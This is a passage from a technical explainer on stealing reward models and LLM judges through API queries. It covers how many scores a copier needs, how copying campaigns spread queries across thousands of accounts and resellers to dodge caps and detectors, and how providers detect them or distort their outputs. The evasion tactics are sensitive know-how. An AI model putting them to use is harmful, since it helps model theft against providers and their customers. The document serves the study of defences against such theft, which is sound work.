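For the second limit, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The copier learns nothing about any other response from the comparisons, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The copier can't do better than pick the best of the relevant responses that appeared in a comparison. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves slowly with more draws. The best of 100 averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. The general bound for $m$ draws is $s\sqrt{2\ln m}$, and allowing for prompts where the best option is to gain nothing changes $m$ to $1+2pM$.

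Aouad and colleagues also construct a method whose gain is within a factor of about 1.4 of this ceiling when $M$ is very large. It compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which reveals their full order. The method still works if the answers are random, following the Bradley-Terry model, because counting each response's wins gives nearly the right order.

The second limit would be the same if the copier had received exact scores, because the proof allows the copier to pick the best response that appeared in any comparison. Hiding the scores therefore doesn't lower the limit in this model, although it does make the limit harder to reach.

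### Copying a 70-billion-parameter reward model

Aouad and colleagues tested the law by copying Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a public reward model with 70 billion parameters, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as surrogates. They took 1,000 prompts that people had put to chatbots, used another Qwen3 model to generate 600 responses to each, and paired the responses to get 300,000 comparisons. They trained surrogates on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then had each surrogate choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest average score the target gave each surrogate's choices at any level of optimisation.

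The table shows how much of the variation in the results each of four fitted curves explains when the surrogate picks the best response. Each curve has a free constant and a free slope.

| Surrogate and answers | $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | $\ln M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% | 53.7% |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 96.3% | 95.7% | 74.3% | 51.1% |
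| 4 billion, exact | 97.2% | 96.3% | 72.1% | 47.6% |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root. They distinguish less clearly between $\sqrt{\ln M}$ and $\ln M$. For the smallest surrogate, the difference was not statistically significant, but for the larger surrogates trained on exact answers, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ predicted better. The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-$n$ selection with an idealised form of reinforcement learning.

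In the noisy runs, a random draw with Bradley-Terry probabilities decided each answer, which reversed 33.6% of the answers. The gain still grew with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so copiers can learn even from preferences this noisy.

### What a tighter cap takes away

Consider a provider that cuts a copier from 300,000 comparisons to 30,000. If the data are the limit and the overlap factor is ignored, the predicted gain falls to

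$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 30{,}000}{\ln 300{,}000}} = \sqrt{\frac{10.31}{12.61}} \approx 0.90$$

of what it was, a loss of about 10%. Cutting the copier to 3,000 comparisons, a hundredth of the original number, loses about 20%.

These figures are probably too low. The hardest optimisation in the experiment, picking the best of 8,192, has a divergence of 8.0. With no overlap factor, $\ln M$ passes 8.0 at about 3,000 comparisons, so under the law more data should have made no difference. But the gains kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons. For the data to be the limit over that whole range, the overlap factor would have to be about 1% or less. Alternatively, the law may match the shape of the curve for a different reason, such as more data making the surrogate more accurate.

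The fitted curves also include a free constant, so the gain needn't be proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$. The table shows how much the predicted losses depend on these choices. The last row is an invented case where the curve starts from zero at 100 comparisons.

| Assumption | Loss from 300,000 to 30,000 | Loss from 300,000 to 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | 10% | 20% |
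| The same, with an overlap factor of 1% | 16% | 35% |
| Gain proportional to $\ln M$ | 18% | 37% |
| $\sqrt{\ln M}$, with no gain at 100 comparisons | 24% | 51% |

Even in the last row, a copier with a hundredth of the answers keeps about half the gain.

The experiment's design makes small budgets look worse than they need to be. Every prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest budget of 600 covered only two prompts. Training also used each comparison only once, with 600 per step, so the surrogate with the smallest budget trained for a single step. A copier with 600 answers would spread them over hundreds of prompts and train on fewer comparisons per step.

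However, Aouad and colleagues used the target to find the level of optimisation at which each surrogate did best. A copier whose access has ended can't do this and might optimise too far. The theory's assumption that scores are independent draws from a bell curve also didn't hold. On four prompts they examined, the distributions all had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. Real surrogates, unlike those in the proof, can also learn about a response from similar ones.

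The law is least reliable for very small budgets. Taken literally and without the overlap factor, it implies that seven comparisons are enough to support picking the best of 16, which is absurd. It predicts how quickly returns diminish, but it is little help in estimating the smallest useful number of answers.

### Why a few hundred answers can now be enough

JudgeStealer's surrogates matched over 70% of GPT-5.4's pairwise verdicts after 270 scores, whereas Gao and colleagues' surrogates had learned almost nothing after 2,000 comparisons. No experiment has isolated the cause, but the two studies differ in several ways that probably matter.

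The biggest difference is probably what the surrogate had learned beforehand. Gao and colleagues started from GPT-3 models and added a new output layer, which had to learn from scratch how to turn the model's internal features into a score. JudgeStealer started from models trained to follow instructions and gave them a prompt that listed the criteria. Such a model can already judge responses, so training only has to move its verdicts towards the target's. Oh and colleagues similarly argue that modern language models learn so much before preference training that a small correction is often enough.

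Sun and colleagues also used easier pairs than Gao and colleagues, who compared responses from a single language model, which tend to be similar in quality. Sun and colleagues took responses from 25 models, ranging from one with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, so many pairs had an obvious winner. A surrogate can agree with the target on 70% of such pairs and still be poor at choosing between two responses from the same model.

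The two studies also tested different things. Sun and colleagues measured agreement on ordinary pairs. This is a much easier test than staying accurate while a language model searches for responses that the surrogate overrates. Their result therefore shows that a few hundred queries can produce a rough grader, but not how many are needed for a reward that is safe to train on.

The evidence from Aouad and colleagues lies between these two. Their surrogates were modern, but they started as base models without instruction training and had a new output layer, like those of Gao and colleagues. The responses for each prompt also came from a single language model. The gains they measured, starting from 600 comparisons, are therefore the best available guide to how much a surrogate can learn from a conventional reward model.

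### Choosing which answers to buy

A copier with a small budget can try to buy only the most informative answers. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested this with public reward models as the source of the answers. Their surrogates were small networks that took in text features computed by public language models. For a surrogate whose score is a linear function of features $\phi$, the information in one comparison is

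$$(\phi_1-\phi_2)(\phi_1-\phi_2)^{\top}\, p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is now the probability that the first response wins. The first part is large when the two responses differ in many ways. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the result is uncertain. It is 0.25 for an even contest, 0.22 at a margin of 0.7, and 0.08 at a margin of 2.4. Shen and colleagues compare the low-information case to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which says little about how good either player is.

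The best method tested picks a batch of comparisons that covers as many directions in the feature space as possible, weighted by uncertainty. It beat the alternatives on two datasets and with features from three language models. It worked better in batches of 125 than of 1,000, because the surrogate could learn from each batch before the next was chosen.

Comparing responses to different prompts usually made learning more efficient too. Few customers need to compare, for example, a poem with a recipe, so a provider that returns preferences could refuse such comparisons with little downside.

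Other work has found smaller benefits. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing pairs for an LLM judge to label, from a pool of responses by 30 language models. They trained a reward model on each resulting dataset and tested its accuracy on Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 benchmark. Random pairs gave 56.8%. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain winner gave 58.7%, a gain within the margin of error. Their best method, which looks for pairs that might differ greatly in quality, gave 62.9%. This result seems to contradict Shen and colleagues. One explanation is that an LLM judge is less reliable on close pairs, so pairs with a clear difference give less noisy training data.

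The variety of response pairs also mattered. When every pair matched a response from a very small Qwen model with one from a much larger Qwen model, the two always differed in quality, but the resulting reward model scored only 39.0%.

Melikidze and colleagues found that careful selection of preference pairs reduced the data needed much more for language models trained directly on the preferences than for reward models. Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen preferences beat those trained on 60,000 random ones, a reduction of more than 80%. Reward models still needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the results of training on the full dataset without active selection, so a developer building a surrogate would need only about a third fewer answers.

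Oh and colleagues didn't find even the first of these savings. They trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters on preferences from several reward models and from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Choosing pairs by uncertainty did no better overall than choosing at random, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did help with one model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs. They tested only one selection method, so their result doesn't rule out Melikidze and colleagues' approach.

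Larger savings are possible for some specialised models. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) covers reward models that mark each step of a mathematical solution. Its method selects the examples the reward model is least sure about from a pool of over a million and has a strong reasoning model label them. The trained model scored 75.0%, then a record, on a test of finding errors in solutions, and labelling its data took an estimated 6% of the model-written text needed for a competing dataset. The competing datasets used different labelling methods, so some of the saving may come from labels that took less text to produce rather than from better choices of examples.

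*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical guarantee on how many labels such methods need, and reports more accurate reward models than earlier selection methods produced. Aouad and colleagues' law assumes the copier chooses pairs without knowing anything about the scores, so it doesn't cover these methods.

All this makes little practical difference to a provider. JudgeStealer's selection added only a few points of agreement. A copier who needs a third fewer answers gains as much as if the cap were 50% higher, which by the law above changes the result by a few per cent.

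### Where a cap would have to be

The number of answers a useful copy needs depends on what the copy is for. Experiments on judges suggest that a modern language model needs a few hundred answers to become a rough grader of ordinary responses. A copy that picks the best of many drafts from one language model probably needs several hundred to a few thousand comparisons, though the lower end is a guess. A copy that can withstand long reinforcement learning may need tens of thousands or more. No experiment has measured how many answers it takes to reproduce a reward model's particular mistakes.

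Honest customers often need as many scores as someone copying the reward model. Picking the best of 16 drafts for each of 500 prompts takes 8,000 scores, and the training run described earlier takes 80,000. A cap low enough to prevent a rough copy would rule out both uses.

Tightening a cap also hurts honest customers more than copiers, even if the provider can hold every copier to it. Halving the cap from 30,000 comparisons to 15,000 halves the number of drafts a customer can compare but, by the law, lowers a copier's gain by about 3%, or about 6% with an overlap factor of 1%.

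Whether a cap applies per month or in total also matters. A copier who trains a language model against a surrogate can stop before over-optimisation, buy fresh comparisons of the model's new responses, and train a new surrogate on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into $k$ such rounds adds $\beta d\ln k$ to the final reward, if each round behaves like the first. They didn't test this, and the formula must fail for very short rounds. But a monthly allowance gives a patient copier new answers for each round, so a lifetime limit would restrict this use more than a monthly limit with the same total.

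## Whether a query limit can be enforced

The training run in the earlier example needed 80,000 scores, but longer runs can need far more. Training a language model by reinforcement learning for 500 steps, with 128 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt, takes 500 × 128 × 8 = 512,000 scores. That is more than the 300,000 comparisons in Aouad and colleagues' largest copying experiment, so a limit that allows this run would also allow copying.

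The developer could even make a copy without sending any extra queries. By the end of the run, the logs contain 64,000 prompts with eight scored responses each. These give about 1.8 million pairs with known margins, though the pairs overlap heavily. Anyone who keeps the logs can train a surrogate on them later, and the provider sees the same traffic whether or not they do.

A limit looks more promising if customers only evaluate models now and then. Comparing two chatbots on 200 prompts takes 400 scores, so a cap of 1,000 scores a month would suit many of these customers. The cap wouldn't stop someone from making a rough copy, but buying 300,000 scores through one account would take 25 years. With 300 accounts it would take a month, so the cap prevents copying on that scale only if the provider can tell that the accounts belong to one customer.

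A theorem in *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models while their owners keep control, shows how the cap depends on the quality of copy the owner wants to prevent. The owner has to keep the number of answers $N$ below

$$N < c\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $d$ measures the model's complexity, $\varepsilon$ is the error the copier can tolerate, $\delta$ is a small probability of failure and $c$ is a constant. $N$ counts every answer the copier receives, through however many accounts. Because $\varepsilon$ is squared, rough copies are much harder to prevent than good ones. A cap that rules out copies with a 20% error has to be about a sixteenth of one that rules out copies with a 5% error. The formula gives no usable number for a reward model, since nobody knows what $d$ should be when the surrogate starts as a language model that can already judge.

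### Anthropic's report of 24,000 accounts

Copiers may spread their queries across many accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using its model Claude to train their own models, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

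| Company | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, and rewrites of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use and the coordination of tools |

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, so a cap of 1,000 would not have affected the average account, though it would have affected some. Moonshot, for example, used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

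Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it believes the companies used commercial proxy services that resell access to American models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with unrelated ones from other customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

Anthropic made these attributions itself and says it has high confidence in them. It cites IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies that had seen the same actors confirmed the attributions. It traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek, and others matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The report describes this evidence but doesn't reproduce it, so outsiders can't check it.

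The DeepSeek campaign was the smallest but the most relevant to reward models. Some of its requests had Claude grade responses against a rubric, so that Claude served as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Anthropic does not say how many requests were for grading, nor whether DeepSeek trained a language model directly on the grades or built a surrogate judge from them.

### How much the volume mattered

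Nathan Lambert, whose textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback was described earlier, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the DeepSeek campaign's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on the company's next big model. Lambert thinks a small team probably ran the campaign without most of the company knowing. The grading could have supplied rewards for a live training run, but Lambert considers this extremely unlikely because the access was so scattered.

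The arithmetic supports Lambert on the training run. Even if all 150,000 exchanges had been single grades, they would have covered only 146 of the 500 steps in the example above. Copying a judge takes far fewer grades. JudgeStealer used 600, and if a tenth of the exchanges were grades, DeepSeek would have had 15,000, or 25 times as many. The exchanges could therefore be plenty for a surrogate judge even though they hardly matter for training a leading chatbot, but nothing in Anthropic's report shows that DeepSeek built such a judge.

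Ordinary distillation can work with relatively few samples too. According to Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard*, which draws on a January 2025 Reuters story, DeepSeek showed that fewer than a million samples from a stronger model could drastically improve a weaker one.

Lambert takes the other two campaigns more seriously. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimates that they yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens of text, compared with 20 billion in a similar training set for the open model Olmo 3. Even that much text may not have been crucial, because a stronger model's answers sometimes make a model trained on them worse, and reinforcement learning needs responses written by the model in training. The point about reinforcement learning is much weaker for judgements, because an outside judge can grade responses that the model in training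 wrote.

### Larger campaigns and government action

Anthropic's countermeasures in February included new detectors, stricter checks on some accounts and sharing technical data with other companies. Anthropic said it then faced a larger campaign between April 22 and June 5. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported on a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts during that period.

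That is about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day. A heavy chatbot user at work could easily send that many, so a daily cap low enough to stop the average account would also have stopped many paying customers. Anthropic asked the US government for help, but Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out that export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation.

The White House had taken up the issue in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that a copied judge may likewise go out of date once the copier loses access.

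On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of systematically extracting capabilities from American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies traced DeepSeek's campaigns to late 2024 and said they targeted Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. The advisory described the campaigns as running "likely with Chinese government awareness".

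The advisory also alleges that the companies gained access through false accounts, cloud platforms and resellers that removed identifying details, and that their systems automatically switched routes when a provider blocked one. CISA's announcement, reproduced in Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, also lists shared premium subscriptions and "systematic quota and cost optimization". If this is accurate, the companies planned their queries around usage limits.

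None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. China's commerce ministry called them groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, which it described as a neutral technique. It threatened countermeasures if the US government acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li also objected that the advisory gave no evidence.

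Chinese officials had made a similar defence in private talks in Chengdu in July, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026. A US official said they called distillation standard practice and were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The official said Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data.

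Chinese developers also seem unsure how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of training data. One person told Reuters that they had asked Beijing's industry regulator about this. A provider trying to enforce a query limit has to make the same distinction, usually with much less information about the customer.

### Recognising a copier by the queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) presents an early detector for image classifiers that uses queries to distinguish copiers from honest customers. It analyses each customer's queries separately. For each new picture, it finds the distance to the nearest of the customer's earlier pictures in the same class. Honest customers' distances tend to follow a bell curve. The copying methods of the time altered earlier pictures by fixed amounts, which produced clusters of nearly equal distances.

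Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA removes the outliers and computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, a standard measure of how well numbers fit a bell curve:

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ are the distances sorted by size, $\bar{x}$ is their average and $a_i$ are fixed weights derived from the bell curve. As with the detector in the JudgeStealer tests, a perfect fit gives 1 and a value below a threshold raises an alarm.

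PRADA caught all three attacks on a model that reads handwritten digits, with no false alarms. It detected two of them within 140 queries and the third after 5,560. For a model that recognises traffic signs, the threshold that gave no false alarms never detected one of the four attacks. A higher threshold caught that attack, but also set off many false alarms for a simulated self-driving car that sent 30 pictures of each sign as it approached.

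PRADA expects the distances between an honest user's queries to follow a bell curve, so it may wrongly flag honest users of a reward model. Eight responses to one prompt are often similar, while responses to different prompts are far apart, so the distances are unlikely to fit that curve. A copier who sends one ordinary response to each of many public prompts might fit it better. Nobody has tested this on reward-model traffic, but *D-ADD* (2025) reports a related weakness for images. PRADA's assumptions suit attacks that mix real pictures with artificial ones, and the paper finds only a subtle gap between honest and malicious scores.

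PRADA also checks each customer separately, and Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that a copier with enough accounts can defeat it. They estimated that a copier with a single account would need at least three to ten dummy queries for every attack query to hide the pattern.

On text queries, PRADA did about as well as chance at telling copiers from honest customers. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, ran PRADA's original test on queries to language models, and it flagged 51.6% of honest customers and 49.0% of copiers.

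Their own detector compares a whole batch of queries with past honest traffic. It takes 1,500 queries, from one account or many, and uses a small language model to turn each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}(\text{old},\text{old}) + \bar{k}(\text{new},\text{new}) - 2\,\bar{k}(\text{old},\text{new})$$

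where $\bar{k}$ is the average similarity between queries from the two groups named. If the old and new queries come from the same source, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the new queries resemble one another more than they resemble the old ones, it rises. To set the alarm threshold, the detector compares batches of honest queries with each other and takes the value that 95% of those comparisons stay below. It needs no examples of copying.

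The table gives the results across 14 combinations of copying and honest queries. The second method, Mahalanobis distance, measures how much each query differs from honest traffic. The third is a version of PRADA that Liu and colleagues adapted to text.

| Copier's share of the 1,500 queries | Flagged by MMD | Flagged by Mahalanobis distance | Flagged by adapted PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
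| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

When copying is rare, even a false alarm rate of 0.3% can make most alarms false. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 batches a day, and 10 of them consist entirely of copying. The detector would catch all 10 but also flag about 30 honest batches, so three out of four alarms would be false. An alarm this unreliable can justify reviewing an account, but hardly banning it automatically.

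Copying is harder to detect in small batches when it is mixed with other requests. When copying made up at least half of a batch, 100 queries were nearly always enough to detect it. When it made up 10%, the detection rate on five of the combinations fell from 93.6% with 1,500 queries to 4.8% with 100. At least one proxy network mixed in other customers' requests. The average account in Anthropic's February report had only about 670 exchanges, so the provider would often need to combine several accounts to fill a large batch.

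Testing the queries from all accounts together wouldn't help much either, because copying would make up too small a share of them. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba averaged 640,000 exchanges a day. If Claude handles more than 12.8 million exchanges a day, that is less than 5% of the total, and the detector misses many cases at that level. The provider has to work out which accounts belong together, using information such as payments and timing, before it can test their queries as a group.

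Liu and colleagues also found that the detector depends on clean records of honest traffic. When they put copying queries into 1% of those records, detection at the 5% share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. At 5% contamination, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest batches. A provider that has been copied for months without noticing might calibrate its detector on records that include the copier's queries.

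None of these tests involved grading requests. The copying queries were medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text derived from Wikipedia, while the honest ones included film reviews, news and ordinary chat, so the detector may partly have learned to tell subjects apart. The honest test queries also came from the same collections as the honest records, so the 0.3% doesn't show how often the detector would flag an honest customer whose queries cover a new subject. For example, a law firm that starts using a reward model previously bought by games companies could easily be mistaken for a copier.

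A copier who tries to look normal may get a worse copy. Liu and colleagues simulated copiers of a film review classifier who chose less conspicuous queries. With one method, detection at the 5% share fell from 84% to 70%, but the copy's agreement with the target also fell, from 78.3% to 70.1%. The loss might be smaller when copying judges, since randomly chosen queries worked nearly as well as carefully selected ones in the JudgeStealer experiments. A detector that sees only queries cannot tell a copier from an honest customer if both draw their queries from the same distribution.

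### Adding identity checks, prices and contracts

Identity checks bring a limit per account closer to a limit per customer. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that copiers had exploited most. A company that sells a specialised reward model to a few hundred businesses can check each customer more thoroughly than a chatbot provider with millions of users can. But a verified customer may be a reseller, and if it removes the details that identify its own customers, the provider can't tell who is sending the queries.

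Shared monitoring can help with resellers and groups of linked accounts. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* recommends comparing account, payment, network and request data to find activity spread across accounts. The agencies want companies to do this jointly, and MeriTalk lists model providers, cloud platforms and API resellers among those that should share information. If a copier divides 300,000 queries among three providers' platforms, the providers might notice the pattern only by combining their data.

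Sharing queries between providers reduces the privacy of honest customers. This matters particularly for customers of a reward model, whose queries may contain responses from an unreleased language model that they won't want competitors to see. Providers could instead share only payment and network identifiers, which would help to link accounts but wouldn't show what the accounts were used for.

If the provider charges per score, splitting queries among accounts doesn't make them cheaper. But copying needs so few scores that the price hardly matters. At a tenth of a cent per score, the 512,000-score training run costs $512 and JudgeStealer's 600 scores cost 60 cents. To make those 600 scores cost $10,000, the provider would have to charge almost $17 per score, and the training run would then cost about $8.5 million.

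A minimum charge per account works better, because at $10,000 a year, a copier who needs 300 accounts to get around a cap would pay $3 million. But the same charge would drive away a customer who wants 400 scores for an occasional evaluation. And if the provider sells a larger allowance for reinforcement learning, a copier with money can buy that.

Flat-rate subscriptions worsen the problem because extra queries cost nothing until the customer reaches the cap. eSecurity Planet lists unusually heavy use for the subscription type as one warning sign.

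Contracts can restrict what customers do with a reward model's scores after receiving them. Of these measures, only contracts address a developer who copies a reward model from old training logs. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competing systems, according to NDTV. A reward model's owner can't just copy those terms, because a ban on all training would rule out reinforcement learning, which may be the customer's main reason for buying scores. The contract needs to allow training a language model on the scores but forbid training another reward model. It could also require customers to delete the scores after a run and let the owner verify the deletion.

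It is less clear whether a court would enforce such terms. In *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT fuels debate over AI building blocks* (2025), the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley doubted that OpenAI would have much of a case even if DeepSeek had trained on its data, and said no model creator had yet tried to enforce such terms. The investment specialist Johnny Zou thought OpenAI could sue for breach of its terms, but that to prove its claim it might have to reveal how it trained its own models. Lambert likewise knew of no action against smaller developers, many of whom had once worried about these terms.

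A negotiated contract with a known company should be easier to enforce than standard terms accepted by an anonymous account, because the provider knows whom to sue. But the provider would still have to find out about the surrogate. A customer who uses one privately to grade its own drafts leaves little evidence other than buying fewer scores.

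## Altering or marking the answers

A provider that can't tell copiers from honest customers has to give both the same answers, but it can distort those answers so that they make poor training data. This defence is called output perturbation. The provider can also watermark the answers by hiding a pattern in them that would later show up in a copy of the model. Nearly all the experiments on these defences used image classifiers, text classifiers or language models that write out their reasoning, so most of the conclusions below about reward models are inferences.

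### Distorting everything except the label

Many of a classifier's customers want only the most likely class. If the classifier rates a picture as 60% dog, 38% wolf and 2% cat, the provider can return 50% dog, 5% wolf and 45% cat instead. The customer still sees dog as the top class, but a surrogate trained on the altered probabilities learns that this dog looks a lot like a cat.

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, replaced the true probability $y_j$ of each class with

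$$\hat y_j = \alpha\Big(y_j - \beta\big(\sigma(\gamma\,\sigma^{-1}(y_j)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ sets the size of the distortion, $\gamma$ sets its shape, and $\alpha$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose there are two classes, with $\beta = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.2$. True probabilities of 79% and 99.9% then both come back as 73%, so a copier who receives 73% can't tell which it was.

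With 19,200 queries, training surrogates on the distorted probabilities reduced their agreement with the target from 82% to 40% on the CIFAR-10 photographs and from 84% to 60% on film reviews. The target's own accuracy fell by two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and stayed the same on five other datasets. The distortion harmed customers who needed the probabilities much more, since those returned for film reviews were wrong by 0.39 on average. The formula can also change the predicted label, as it did for about 15% of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

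A copier can avoid most of the effect of distorted probabilities by ignoring them and training only on the labels, meaning the winning classes. On CIFAR-10, a surrogate trained this way agreed with the target 78% of the time, four points less than one trained on undistorted probabilities. Lee and colleagues expected this. They aimed to make the probabilities useless so that the copier would have to work from labels, which takes more queries. On CIFAR-10, reaching 78% agreement took 4,800 queries with true probabilities and 19,200 with labels. On handwritten digits, the increase was about 64-fold. At best, then, distorting the probabilities protects the target only as much as returning labels alone.

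A copier who knows the formula used to distort the answers may also try to undo it. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) describe in *ModelGuard* how a copier can apply the provider's distortion to many possible true answers, keep those that lead to the answer received, and average them. ModelGuard's distortions are designed to leave such a copier as uncertain as possible about the true answer, while limiting the total change to each set of probabilities and keeping the winning class. Tang and colleagues report that it resists these copiers significantly better than earlier defences and distorts the answers less. But because ModelGuard never changes the winning class, it doesn't affect a copier who trains on labels alone.

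### Misleading only on unusual inputs

To hinder label-only copying, a provider has to return some wrong labels. In *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) tried to give them only to copiers. They noticed that people copying an image classifier often lack suitable pictures and send unsuitable ones, such as pictures of cats to a model that identifies dog breeds. The model is usually less confident about such pictures. If its highest class probability is above a threshold, the provider returns the model's unaltered answer. Below the threshold, the provider shifts the answer towards that of a second model trained to be wrong.

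This defence lowered the surrogates' accuracy by up to 40%, and lowered accuracy for honest customers by less than 0.5%. On a set of flower pictures, the surrogate reached 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under an older defence that mixes some misleading probabilities into every answer. The target model was about equally accurate under both defences in that comparison.

The method would probably work much less well for a reward model, because someone copying one has plenty of suitable inputs. A reward score also isn't a measure of confidence, so the provider would need another way to recognise unusual responses.

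Honest customers also send unusual responses, and often care most about those. Reinforcement learning gradually moves a language model towards responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If the provider returned false scores for these, some bad responses would score highly and training would reinforce them. A safety team testing strange or harmful responses would get false scores too. The defence would work best against someone studying the reward model's weaknesses offline, because they need true scores for these inputs, but it would also make the product unreliable for honest customers.

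### Bending the scale of a reward model

For a reward model that returns scores, the nearest equivalent to preserving the label is preserving the order of the scores. A provider could pass every score through a secret function that keeps this order but distorts the gaps between scores, so that 2.1, 1.4 and −0.3 from the earlier example become 10, 1 and 0. Customers could still pick the best draft. Because the same function applies to every prompt, they could also filter a dataset by a fixed cutoff, which they can't do with rankings.

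The copier loses the true margins but keeps every preference. The loss is small, given that a surrogate trained only on preferences matched 83% of GPT-5.4's pairwise verdicts in one of Sun and colleagues' tests.

Distorting the scores does more harm to anyone who averages them. Response B has a true score of 1.4, higher than the 0.9 average for an even mixture of A and C, but its distorted score is 1, against 5 for the mixture. A customer who compares two chatbots by their average score could therefore choose the worse one, and a developer using the scores for reinforcement learning could train a model to take gambles that the real reward model would score lower.

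Lee and colleagues tested something similar on classifiers by adding random noise to the probabilities without changing the order of the classes. The surrogate's agreement with the target fell from 82% to 46% on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 95% on pictures of clothing. Lee and colleagues called the effect unpredictable. A copier who noticed the noise could also train on the order of the classes instead.

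Distortions that change the order would hinder this copier, but they also give honest customers wrong answers. The inequality behind ModelGuard makes the conflict precise. For a single number, if $y$ is the true value and $\tilde y$ is anyone's best estimate of it from the number returned, then

$$E\big[(\tilde y-y)^2\big] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2\pi e}\,e^{2h}$$

where $h$ is the entropy of the true value, a measure of how uncertain it remains after the answer arrives. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the right-hand side is $s^2$, so the typical error is at least $s$. The inequality covers every method of estimation, including an honest customer's. A classifier's customers may not mind, because they mainly want the label. A reward model's customers are paying for the number. *Model Privacy* (2025) develops a general theory of this trade-off between protection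 and usefulness, and applies it to methods that predict numbers as well as to neural networks.

### Noise and the customer who asks once

The simplest distortion that can change the order is random noise. Suppose the provider adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score, and a customer compares two responses whose true scores are 0.5 apart. The noise in the difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the worse response comes out ahead with probability

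$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 36\%$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below $z$.

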